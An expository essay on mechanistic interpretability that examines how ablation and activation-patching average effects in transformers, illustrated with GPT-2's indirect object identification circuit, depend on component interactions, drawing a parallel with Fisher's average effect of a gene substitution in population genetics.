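# How meaningful are average effects of ablating or steering neural network components when components interact?

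## What is the average effect of a network component, and what is it averaged over?

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Developers design the training process but not the computation the network learns, so researchers have to analyze the network after training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes this work in three steps: break the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test the hypothesis.

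Much of the evidence about what components do comes from one kind of experiment. A researcher disables or alters one component, runs the network, notes how far the output moves, does the same on many more inputs, and reports the mean. This mean is the component's average effect. The difficulty is that components take each other's outputs as inputs. The same alteration can matter a great deal in one run and not at all in the next, and sometimes it helps in one and hurts in the other. The mean is still a perfectly good number. It may just not be the size of anything that happened in any of the runs. (Population geneticists have the same difficulty with genes, and a much older definition of an average effect to go with it.)

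### Transformers and what researchers do to them

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position. Every head and every MLP takes its input from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back into it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

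The residual stream is a sum of contributions, so removing a component's contribution leaves the others unchanged along the direct route to the logits, at least roughly. But later heads and MLPs also take the changed stream as input, so their outputs change too. Because they are not linear functions of the stream, the effects of removing different components don't generally add.

Here, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP, a single neuron, a learned feature, or a row of weights. Its activation is the value it outputs in a given run. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, a mean, a value from another input, or a fitted constant.

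Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving its activations, and then running it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation overwritten by the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching a component that only represents the prompt's language doesn't cause this shift, since both prompts are in English. When one prompt elicits the behaviour of interest (the clean prompt) and the other doesn't (the corrupted one), patching a corrupted activation into the clean run is called noising, and the reverse is called denoising.

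Steering adds a vector to the activations during a run to push the output towards some behaviour. A weight edit changes the parameters, so it affects every later run, and is usually meant to alter one fact or behaviour.

Activation patching and weight ablation measure different things. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) compares them in an idealised model and concludes that patching moves a contrast between two inputs, while ablation removes a level. If a network stores something redundantly, patching can show an effect and ablation can show none without either experiment being wrong.

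### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence on interacting components comes from one small case. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated examples, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them.

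Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, meaning a set of components that they claim carries it out. The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. In the table, a head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight in what it copies.

| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before |
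| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | Use that copied information to produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name movers (3) | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers (2) | Also attend to the name, but write against it, lowering the score for "Mary" |
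| Backup name movers (8) | Take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found the backups unexpectedly, when they ablated all three name movers together to make sure they had missed no copies. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss within the same run, an effect now called self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, but they did not test this.

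The circuit is about as close to a known correct answer as the field has for a real language model, but it is incomplete. It keeps 87% of the logit difference when run alone, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart. The intact model's logit difference is 3.56.

### From one effect to an average

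We can write the network's output as f(x, s), where x is the input and s is a list with one entry per component, 1 if the component is on and 0 if it is ablated. In an ordinary run, every entry is 1. The output has to be a single number, such as the logit difference. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) uses nearly this notation.

The context of component i is everything else that bears on its effect in a run: the input and the states of all the other components. In one context, its effect is

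d(i; x, s) = f(x, s with i on) − f(x, s with i ablated)

A positive value means that the component helps. In a given context and with a fixed replacement value, the network returns the same output each time, so two runs give d exactly. But d varies with the context, and the average effect is its mean over a stated distribution of contexts. The distribution needs to be stated because there are three quite different things to average over.

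One option is to average over prompts, varying x while leaving every other component on. Wang and colleagues did this in their path patching on IOI, averaging over sentences from 15 templates. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that such a result establishes the effect only for that distribution of prompts. The other components' activations change from prompt to prompt, so the average covers some variety of internal states, but only those that the prompts produce in a network with no other component removed.

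We can also average over the states of the other components, s, while keeping the input fixed. Shah and colleagues ablate a random 5% or 10% of all components, repeat this tens of thousands of times for a single example, and fit one coefficient per component by linear regression. Each coefficient summarises what a component contributes, on that example, to a network that always has some components ablated.

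Replacement values are the least visible of the three. "Ablated" is not a single condition, since something has to stand where the component's output was. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make this explicit by writing the loss of an ablated model as an expectation over inputs and, separately, over the replacement value. In resample ablation the replacement comes from another randomly drawn prompt, and the researcher averages the resulting outputs. In mean ablation the researcher averages the activations beforehand and runs the network once on the result. For a nonlinear network, the output at the average activation is not the average of the outputs, so these two procedures estimate different quantities even when they draw on the same prompts. (The choice of replacement value can also change how important a component looks.)

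A typical study of single heads, then, averages over prompts while keeping the other heads on and using one kind of replacement. Shah and colleagues instead fix the prompt and the replacement and average over states of the other components. A reader could reasonably take either average as "the importance of this component", but the two need not agree, even in sign.

### Interaction

Suppose a network has two components of interest, A and B, and these (invented) logit differences:

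| | B on | B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A on | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| A ablated | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| **Effect of A** | **+1.0** | **−0.9** |

A helps when B is on and hurts when B is ablated. If B is on in half of all contexts, the average effect of A is 0.05, so A seems to do nothing. If B is on in nine out of ten contexts, the average is 0.81, even though A itself hasn't changed.

The pairwise interaction is the joint effect minus both single effects. Ablating A and B together costs 3.0 − 1.9 = 1.1, ablating A alone costs 1.0, and ablating B alone costs 2.0, so the interaction is 1.1 − 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.9. That is also exactly how far A's effect moves, from +1.0 to −0.9, when B goes. If the interaction were zero, A would have the same effect in both columns and the two components would be additive. (Authors who count upwards from the state with everything off get the same number with the opposite sign.)

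Even simple functions can produce reversals like this. In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris use the XOR function, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Switching the second input on raises the output if the first is 0 and lowers it if the first is 1. If the first input is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, the average effect of switching on the second is zero, even though doing so changes the output every time. Their other example is the product of x and y. The effect of moving x away from its mean is that distance times y, so the average effect is the distance times the mean of y. If y is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, its mean is 0, a value y never takes, and the average effect is zero.

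Ablating the heads outside the IOI circuit can also have opposite effects, depending on whether the circuit is intact. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treated the 26 heads of the circuit as one component and the other 118 heads as another, and ablated them by patching in activations from corrupted prompts. Ablating the other heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 with the circuit intact, but raised it by 1.08 with the circuit ablated. The interaction is −2.52, larger in magnitude than either effect.

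Backups produce an interaction of the other sign. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that ablating the three name movers took only 0.28 off a logit difference of 2.57, but that ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. (Their share of damage from the name movers alone, about 11%, differs from the 5% of Wang and colleagues, who used other prompts and replaced activations with means rather than zeros.)

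Gong and colleagues write the effect of ablating more than two components as the sum of the single effects plus a term for every pair, every triple, and so on up to the full set. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so nobody measures them all. MacLeod and colleagues observe that leaving interactions unmeasured amounts to assuming that they are zero. They suggest a check that takes little compute, which is to ablate several components together and compare the result with the sum of the separate effects. A mismatch proves that some of the components interact, while a match is weaker evidence that they don't, because interactions can cancel.

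Noising and denoising give two readings from a table like the invented one. Noising measures a component's effect while the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt, and denoising measures it while the rest runs on the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either one is enough, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour, while corrupting A alone changes nothing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two measurements equals the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. For one of the name movers, head 9 in layer 9, the average effect over the same 1,000 pairs of prompts is 2.575 by denoising and 0.294 by noising.

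### What an average might be for

Researchers want at least three things from an average effect, and they ask different things of it.

Average effects need the least accuracy when they are used to rank components. Someone searching a model for heads to study further needs the order to be roughly right, even if the magnitudes are poor. A component whose effect is always positive but ranges from tiny to huge will still rank near the top. But the order also depends on the context. That name mover ranks first among the 144 heads under denoising and twelfth under noising.

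Predicting the effect of a new intervention requires the right magnitude in the context where the intervention will take place. The average of 0.05 in the invented table is off by about a full logit in either column, though it correctly forecasts the mean over many contexts drawn in the same proportions. The presence of interactions does not determine how well an additive prediction will do in a real network, so this has to be measured. Shah and colleagues state that a sum of separate effects is the wrong form for a network full of nonlinear interactions, yet they report that such sums accurately predict the outcomes of unseen random ablations.

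Explaining a mechanism requires the most, because an explanation has to cover the conditions under which a component does what it does. Sharkey and colleagues would test an explanation by whether it predicts the network's behaviour, including how specific ablations affect later components. The 5% drop from ablating the name movers accurately describes what that ablation does to an otherwise intact GPT-2 small, and would reliably predict the result of repeating it, but it fails as an explanation. It would imply that the name movers hardly matter to the task, when in the undamaged model they are the heads that write "Mary" to the output.

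## How do geneticists define an average effect when genes interact?

Suppose a geneticist wants to know how one variant of a gene affects an animal's height. They could test this directly by swapping the variant into newly fertilised eggs and measuring how much taller or shorter the animals grow. But animals carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and the effect of swapping one copy can depend on the other copy (dominance) or on genes elsewhere in the genome (epistasis). Geneticists call everything else in the genome the background, and it plays the same role for a gene as the context does for a network component.

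Lee, Vattikuti and Chow (2015), in *Uncovering the Genetic Architectures of Quantitative Traits*, explain why geneticists can't measure an allele's effect in every genetic background. The human genome has roughly 10 million sites where a single letter of DNA varies and both versions, or alleles, have a frequency above 1%. A person has zero, one or two copies of a given allele at each site, so these sites alone allow 3 to the power of 10 million genotypes. Even a genotype made up only of common alleles may belong to no living person. Geneticists therefore have to use an average effect and choose how to define it.

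### Fisher's weighted average

The standard answer comes from Ronald Fisher, a founder of both modern statistics and population genetics, who introduced the average effect of a gene substitution in 1930. Lee and colleagues write it as a weighted average:

α = Σ wₖΔₖ / Σ wₖ

Here Δₖ is the change in the trait when one allele replaces another in background k, and wₖ is the weight of that background. As it stands this doesn't help much, because computing it seems to require every Δₖ. The formula is only an advance if the weights make that unnecessary. Fisher's weights do, because Fisher (1941), in *Average Excess and Average Effect of a Gene Substitution*, defined α as a regression coefficient, which fixes the weights indirectly. The definition has four steps:

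1. Give each genome its genotypic value, G. Walsh (2023), in *Introduction to Quantitative Genetics*, defines this as the average trait value for that genotype over the whole range of environments.
2. For each gene, count the copies of the chosen allele in each genome.
3. Find the constant and the coefficients, one per gene, for which the constant plus the sum of coefficient times count comes closest to G. "Closest" means the smallest mean squared error over the population, so a common genome counts for more than a rare one.
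4. Read off the coefficient of the gene in question. This is its average effect.

The weights come from the frequencies of genomes in the population, so the geneticist never has to list the backgrounds. The fitted sum for a genome is its additive value, A. The remainder, R, is G minus A, and it contains whatever dominance and epistasis the sum doesn't account for.

### Two genes that need each other

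An invented example shows how this definition applies when genes interact. Suppose each organism carries one copy of each gene instead of two, so dominance plays no role. A trait, scored 1 if present and 0 if absent, appears only in organisms that have both variant A of one gene and variant B of another. A and B occur independently, with frequencies p and q.

Adding A to an organism raises the trait by 1 if the organism has B and has no effect otherwise. If a fraction q of organisms have B, the average effect of A is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q. The average effect is therefore 0.5 in a population where half the organisms have B, and 0.9 in one where 90% do.

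Least squares gives the same coefficients. Write a = 1 for an organism with A and a = 0 for one without, and likewise b for B. The trait is the product ab, and its best additive fit is

pq + q(a − p) + p(b − q)

which leaves a remainder of (a − p)(b − q). With both frequencies at 0.5, the four kinds of organism are equally common and look like this:

| Organism | Trait | Additive value | Remainder |
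|---|---|---|---|
| Neither variant | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| A only | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| B only | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both variants | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |

The additive value is wrong for every organism, and for one kind it is −0.25, a value the trait can't take. Still, the additive values account for two-thirds of the trait's variance (0.125 of 0.1875), and the remainders account for the other 0.0625.

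The last two numbers add up to the first, and least squares guarantees this. In general, the variance of a sum of two parts is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance:

Var(G) = Var(A) + Var(R) + 2 Cov(A, R)

If the remainder were still correlated with some gene, we could reduce the squared error by adjusting that gene's coefficient. At the best fit no such adjustment is left, so the remainder is uncorrelated with every gene and therefore with any weighted sum of them, including A, which makes the covariance term zero. With coefficients of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the two parts would have variances of 0.08 and 0.0675, and the other 0.04 of the total variance would be twice their covariance. Lee and colleagues point out that minimising any other measure of error allows this term to be nonzero, in which case the remainder still contains something that a sum of separate effects could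 have predicted.

Geneticists call the variance of A the additive variance. When genes are independent and organisms have one copy of each, a gene whose variant has frequency p and average effect α contributes p(1 − p)α² to it. With two copies and random mating, the gene contributes twice that. In the example, each gene contributes 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and the additive variance is two thirds of the total, even though neither variant does anything alone. A large additive share is therefore compatible with a mechanism that isn't additive at all. The share measures how well a sum of separate effects tracks the trait in one population, and its size for real traits has to be determined empirically.

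### When genes occur together

In the example, the average effect of A equals a simpler quantity, which Fisher called the average excess. The average excess is the mean trait among organisms with A minus the mean among organisms without it, here q − 0 = q. The two quantities differ when genes are correlated in the population.

Geneticists call a correlation between alleles at different sites linkage disequilibrium. It's common between sites that lie close together on a chromosome, and Lee and colleagues mention that natural selection or the choice of similar mates can also produce a slight correlation between distant ones. Suppose that both variants keep their frequency of 0.5 but now occur together more often than chance would have it:

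| | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Share with A and B | 25% | 40% |
| Share with A only | 25% | 10% |
| Share with B only | 25% | 10% |
| Share with neither | 25% | 40% |
| Average excess of A | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average effect of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean change from adding A to a random organism without it | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Mean change from removing A from a random organism with it | −0.5 | −0.8 |

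In the correlated population, 80% of the organisms with A have the trait and none of the others do, so A's average excess is 0.8. Part of this is due to B, which most organisms with A also have. If the trait depended on B alone, 80% of the organisms with A and 20% of the others would have it. A's average excess would then be 0.6, even though A would have no effect on the trait and its average effect would be zero.

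The regression corrects for B because it includes B as a predictor. With just two genes of this kind, it weights the effect of A in each background by how common that background is, multiplied by the variance of A within it. Organisms with and without B are equally common here, and A has a variance of 0.16 in both groups, so the effects of 1 and 0 get equal weight and average to 0.5. A background in which every organism had A would get no weight, however common it was, because it would contain no organisms without A for comparison.

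Something similar happens within a single gene when organisms have two copies. Falconer (1985), in *A note on Fisher's 'average effect' and 'average excess'*, expresses the departure from random mating by an inbreeding coefficient F, which is 0 when mates pair at random and 1 when inbreeding is complete. He shows that

average excess = (1 + F) × average effect

Under random mating, an allele's average excess and average effect are equal. In a fully inbred population, the excess is twice the effect, because any animal with one copy of the allele has a second one, and the excess includes the effects of both. When breeders or natural selection favour high values of a trait, the resulting change in an allele's frequency is proportional to its average excess, and the change in the trait caused by that shift in frequency is proportional to its average effect.

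(A network researcher would get something like an average excess by comparing runs in which a head happened to be active with runs in which it didn't, without intervening at all. Ablation was supposed to improve on that.)

### The average effect as an experiment

A regression coefficient describes a population as it is. Fisher also described the average effect as the result of an intervention, the change in the population's total when someone experimentally replaces one allele with the other "without change in the environment, or the mating system". If the two were equal, we could use the coefficient to predict the effect of changing the gene.

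Falconer checked and found that in general they aren't. He took the experiment to mean picking genes of one type at random and changing them to the other. The last two rows of the table show the problem. In the correlated population, adding A to random organisms that lack it raises the trait by 0.2 on average, because most of them lack B as well. Removing A from random organisms that have it lowers the trait by 0.8. Neither change is the same size as the average effect, which is 0.5. Falconer, who was considering a single gene with dominance, concluded that the experimental description holds only if mating is random or dominance is absent.

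Lee and Chow (2013), in *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect*, argue that he had overlooked Fisher's proviso. If the substitutions must not change the mating system, then the experimenter can't pick genes just anyhow. She has to balance the substitutions so that alleles go on combining into genotypes by the same rules as before. For one gene with two alleles they make this exact. Let P, 2Q and R be the frequencies of organisms with zero, one and two copies of the new allele. The experimenter has to keep the ratio

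λ = Q² / (PR)

constant, and it equals 1 when mating is random. Her two possible substitutions are from zero copies to one and from one copy to two. To keep λ constant she must carry them out in the proportion P(Q + R) to R(P + Q), and the average change per substitution is then exactly the regression coefficient.

Their numerical example has 100 organisms, 40 with no copies of the allele, 40 with one and 20 with two. The first copy raises the trait by 3 and the second lowers it by 2. The required ratio of first-copy to second-copy additions is 4 to 3, so the experimenter adds a first copy to four organisms and a second copy to three. The total change is 4 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 6 over seven substitutions, which gives an average effect of 6/7, the same as the slope of the regression. Falconer's random replacement would instead give a rise of 4/3 when the allele is added and a fall of 1/2 when it is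 removed.

The same method works for the correlated pair of variants above. If the experimenter adds A to equal numbers of organisms with and without B, she preserves the association between A and B (measured as an odds ratio) and gets 0.5.

The experiment is harder to specify with more genes and two copies of each. Lee and Chow looked for measures of association that the experimenter could hold constant without knowing anything about the trait, and found that in general none will work. In one example with two genes, they held all the natural candidates constant and the change in the trait still differed from the regression's prediction by nearly 12%. For the two to match, the changes in association must average to zero, with genotypes weighted more heavily the further they lie from the additive fit. So the experimenter needs the remainders from the regression before she can design the experiment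 that is supposed to give the regression its meaning. Lee and Chow argue that this isn't circular, because she can first establish the genotypic values by experiment. Their logic seems right to me, but the procedure is more complicated than changing a gene and seeing what happens.

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, raise a different objection. They study pairs of organisms in which the cost of helping depends on whether the partner also helps, a problem with the same algebra as Fisher's. They accept the result about λ but point out that Fisher never gave an independent reason for holding λ constant. The correlation between partners is an equally natural measure of who pairs with whom, and keeping one constant doesn't keep the other constant. If helpers go from 1/2 to 3/4 of the population while the correlation stays at 1/2, λ falls from 1/9 to 3/35. An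 experimenter who held the correlation constant would therefore use different weights and get a different average. On their account, the only reason to hold λ constant instead is that it makes the experiment agree with the regression.

This objection applies only when genes are correlated. If they are independent, every reasonable way of leaving the associations alone gives the same result, and the regression coefficient, the average excess and the effect of a random replacement are all equal, as in the first column of the table. Network researchers can make components independent by switching them on and off with independent coin flips. Geneticists mostly have to study populations as they are, although Lee and colleagues expect that the simple formula for independent genes will rarely be a poor approximation.

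The experimental reading also avoids mistakes that a regression on observed traits can't rule out. Lee and Chow retell an apocryphal story about a "chopstick gene". A geneticist who studies skill with chopsticks in a mixed sample of Europeans and East Asians will find many alleles that predict it, because the two groups differ both in allele frequencies and in how often they use chopsticks. The regression assigns these alleles an effect, but changing them in an embryo would not affect the person's skill with chopsticks.

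Selection can also distort a coefficient that was initially correct. Lee and Chow simulated 20,000 organisms in which each copy of an allele adds 0.10 to the probability of surviving to mate, and random variation in the environment adds or subtracts 0.3. The regression slope was 0.100 at fertilisation but 0.060 among the survivors at mating time. The allele's effect had not changed, but organisms that survived without it had mostly had favourable environments, so the survivors' genes and environments were no longer independent.

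A parent with two different alleles passes one of them on at random, so comparisons within families resemble a randomised trial. *Identifying Causal Genotype–Phenotype Relationships for Population-Sampled Parent–Child Trios* makes this explicit and defines the average causal effect of a transmitted allele as the expected trait with it minus the expected trait without it. Lee and colleagues report that estimates from unrelated people generally agree with estimates from within families, which supports the causal reading. However, a family comparison can't by itself distinguish an allele's effect from the effects of its close neighbours on the chromosome, which are usually inherited with it.

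### A number that belongs to a population

If the average effect in this experimental sense isn't zero, the substitution changes the trait in at least one genetic background. The average can be zero even when the substitution changes the trait, because positive and negative effects can cancel, but Lee and colleagues consider exact cancellation extremely unlikely for genes. The average effect also predicts how the population mean responds to a small change in an allele's frequency, as long as the associations between genes don't change.

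The additive forecast is less accurate for large changes. In the two-gene example, the mean of the trait is pq, or 0.25 when both frequencies are 0.5. Suppose a breeder raises both frequencies by 0.5, to 1. Each variant has an average effect of 0.5, so the additive forecast is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. But every organism now has both variants, so the mean is 1. The forecast leaves out the interaction and treats the average effects as constants, although each rises from 0.5 to 1 as the frequencies change.

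Natural selection also changes the gene frequencies on which average effects typically depend, as *Causal attribution by the chain rule* notes. Lee and Chow add that the definition leaves out knock-on effects. In their example, taken from Fisher, a gene substitution raises milk yield, so the next generation of females is better nourished and gives still more milk. The average effect includes only the first increase.

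Livestock breeders run into the dependence on population as a practical problem. They often select pigs and poultry within purebred lines but sell crosses between the lines, so they need to know whether an allele that is good in one line will be good in the cross. Duenk, Bijma and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the purebred-crossbred genetic correlation from the genetic variance components*, work this out for a gene F that interacts with a gene G. With effects that add within each gene, and an interaction between the genes, the average effect of F is

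α = a − (1 − 2p)ε

where a is the effect of F on its own, ε is the strength of the interaction, and p is the frequency of the relevant allele of G. The frequency of F itself doesn't appear. Take a = 1 and ε = 2 (again invented numbers). In a line where p is 0.1, the average effect of F is −0.6. In a line where p is 0.9, it is +2.6. In the cross between them p is 0.5, and the average effect is 1, halfway between the two. A breeder in the first line would select against an allele that improves the animals she sells. The biology is the same in all three populations, since Duenk and colleagues assume identical values of a and ε throughout, and only the frequency of the other gene differs.

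So "the average effect of F" is an incomplete description unless it specifies the population. *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* distinguishes an allele's effect in one individual from its mean effect across a specific group, and includes the group in the definition of the mean effect.

In these terms, ablating one component at a time in an intact network corresponds to a population in which every other variant has a frequency of 1. If the output is 1 when both A and B are present and 0 otherwise, ablating either one lowers the output by 1, so their effects sum to 2.

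## What does ablating one component in an intact network measure?

Ablating one component while leaving all the others on measures its effect in only one state of the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show exactly how far this effect can differ from the component's own contribution to the output, though researchers often treat the two as the same.

### Four runs

Take a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt and one attention head. A change of prompt can reach the output through the head or around it. The routes around the head are the residual stream that arrives at its layer and the other heads in that layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these routes the head's bypass. (For an MLP, the bypass is just the stream it reads from.) By patching, a researcher can give the head and its bypass clean or corrupted values separately, which makes four runs:

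| | Head clean | Head corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Bypass clean** | Y(1,1), the ordinary clean run | Y(1,0), noising |
| **Bypass corrupted** | Y(0,1), denoising | Y(0,0), the ordinary corrupted run |

Y is the output, such as the logit difference. The first number is the state of the bypass, and the second is the state of the head. Later layers compute as usual from whatever they receive.

Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores the head:

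pure indirect effect = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)

Noising starts from the clean run and corrupts the head:

noising effect = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)

The difference between them is the interaction between the head and its bypass:

interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

So the noising effect is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. This is only arithmetic on four outputs, so it holds for any network. The interaction is positive when the head does more in clean surroundings than in corrupted ones. (This counts upwards from the corrupted state, so its sign is the reverse of the one in the earlier examples, which counted down from the intact network.)

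The vocabulary comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that doesn't. For example, an epidemiologist might ask how much of a drug's effect on strokes is due to lower blood pressure. Here the change of prompt corresponds to the drug, and the head corresponds to blood pressure.

The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Judea Pearl, who introduced it in 2001, used it for the effect that denoising measures. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a convention common in epidemiology and use it for the effect that noising measures, which includes the interaction.

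The total effect of changing the prompt is the sum of the pure indirect effect, the pure direct effect (Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), the effect of restoring the bypass alone) and the interaction. The interaction appears only when both the head and the bypass change, so it doesn't belong to either of them. Noising either one would include the whole interaction in that component's effect, so the two noising effects together count it twice. This is why the two genes that need each other each had an effect of 1 on a trait that only goes from 0 to 1.

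We can also put the two experiments on the geneticists' scale. Suppose that the bypass is clean in a fraction q of contexts and corrupted in the others. The head's average effect is then

pure indirect effect + q × interaction

Denoising gives the value at q = 0, and noising gives the value at q = 1. In general, neither value is the average effect, just as no single population gives an allele's average effect in all populations.

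### Why the interaction rarely vanishes

In a transformer, the residual stream carries everything past each component, so the prompt can affect the output without going through the head. Noising and denoising the head can therefore give different results. They would agree if every route went through the head, because setting its activation would then set the output. Later layers receive only the sum of what the head adds and what bypassed it, and they contain nonlinear steps such as normalisation and the softmax (which turns a head's raw attention scores into weights), so the effect of what the head adds depends on what was already in the stream.

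An invented example with single numbers instead of vectors shows how denoising and noising can give different effects. The stream is the sum of what the head and the bypass contribute, and the later computation squares it. On the corrupted prompt both contribute 0, and on the clean prompt the head contributes 1 and the bypass 3. The output is 16 for the clean run, 9 with only the head corrupted, 1 with only the head restored, and 0 for the corrupted run. Denoising therefore gives an effect of 1 − 0 = 1 and noising gives 16 − 9 = 7, so the interaction is 7 − 1 = 6.

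This 6 is the product of three numbers: the distance the head moves (1), the distance the bypass moves (3), and the second derivative of the square function (2). Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version for vectors:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in its bypass. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the values of the stream in the four runs. It measures how curved the later computation is in the region between those runs. It follows that

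|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (greatest curvature in the parallelogram)

The interaction is zero if the output of either the component or its bypass doesn't change, or if the later computation adds the effects of the two changes, as it does when it is linear over that region. Otherwise, the interaction can be positive or negative. It is positive when the later computation steepens as its input grows, as squaring does, and negative when the later computation levels off. The interaction also includes self-repair, because a backup head in a later layer is part of the later computation.

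The interaction can be much smaller than the bound, because components can move a long way in directions along which the later computation has little curvature. Finding the greatest curvature would also be harder than measuring the interaction, which takes only one more patched run. The bound is useful for identifying which choices make the interaction larger or smaller. One of these is the choice of corrupted prompt, because it determines how far each component moves.

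The unit of output also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability of that answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the logit started. Two components whose contributions to a logit add up can therefore interact strongly when the researcher measures probability. This is one reason they prefer the logit difference, which is close to a linear function of the final residual stream. Accuracy is even worse than probability, because it changes only when a component pushes the right answer past its competitors, which depends on what all the other components have contributed.

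Compiled toy models understate the problem. Researchers often test interpretability methods on them because the right answer is known in advance. Tracr, for example, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. It gives each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream and leaves out normalisation, so components that don't use each other's results have little chance to interfere. Compiling a program also doesn't create backups that the programmer didn't write. A program that contains an AND will still produce an interaction, but the compiled model lacks most of the ways that components come to interact in a trained network. Agreement between noising and denoising in a compiled model is therefore weak evidence that they will agree in GPT-2.

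### Two rankings of the same heads

How much this matters in trained models varies widely with the task and the corruption. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two measures' rankings. For subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject), the rank correlation was 0.996, so either measure would do. For IOI, it was 0.919 with symmetric token replacement, which swaps tokens for similar ones, and 0.509 with a corruption that replaces all the names so that none occurs twice. In GPT-2 medium, the next model up in size, it fell to 0.15.

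Head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9), the head from the first section, helps explain the 0.509. A corrupted prompt repeats no name, so it doesn't single out "Mary" as the answer. Restoring this name mover's clean output on the corrupted prompt raises the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting its output on the clean prompt lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The interaction is −2.281, so nearly nine-tenths of the pure effect is absent when the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt.

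L9H9 appears helpful by both measures. Another name mover, L9H6, has the second-highest pure effect of all the heads (+1.085), but its noising effect is −0.473, which ranks 142nd. A researcher who ran only the noising experiment would conclude that L9H6 was among the heads most harmful to the task. By the formula above, L9H6's average effect would be zero if the bypass were clean in about 70% of contexts.

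Other heads move in the opposite direction:

| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Denoising (rank) | Noising (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
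| L4H11 | Previous-token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

The top head by noising, L8H6, ranks 133rd by denoising. It helps turn the name movers' attention away from "John", which helps the answer only if the prompt also supplies the repeated name and the name movers are attending to the right sentence. The circuit's nine induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads also depend on other conditions to affect the answer. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only L5H5 does by denoising.

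Noising is weaker at detecting redundant heads. Four of the eight backups behave much like name movers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that these rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising. The top 26 heads by noising include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads, while the top 26 by denoising include 14. Both lists omit the two negative name movers and L11H2, a harmful backup head. Ranking by magnitude and ignoring sign would easily recover these three, but not a head like L4H11, whose pure effect is 0.001.

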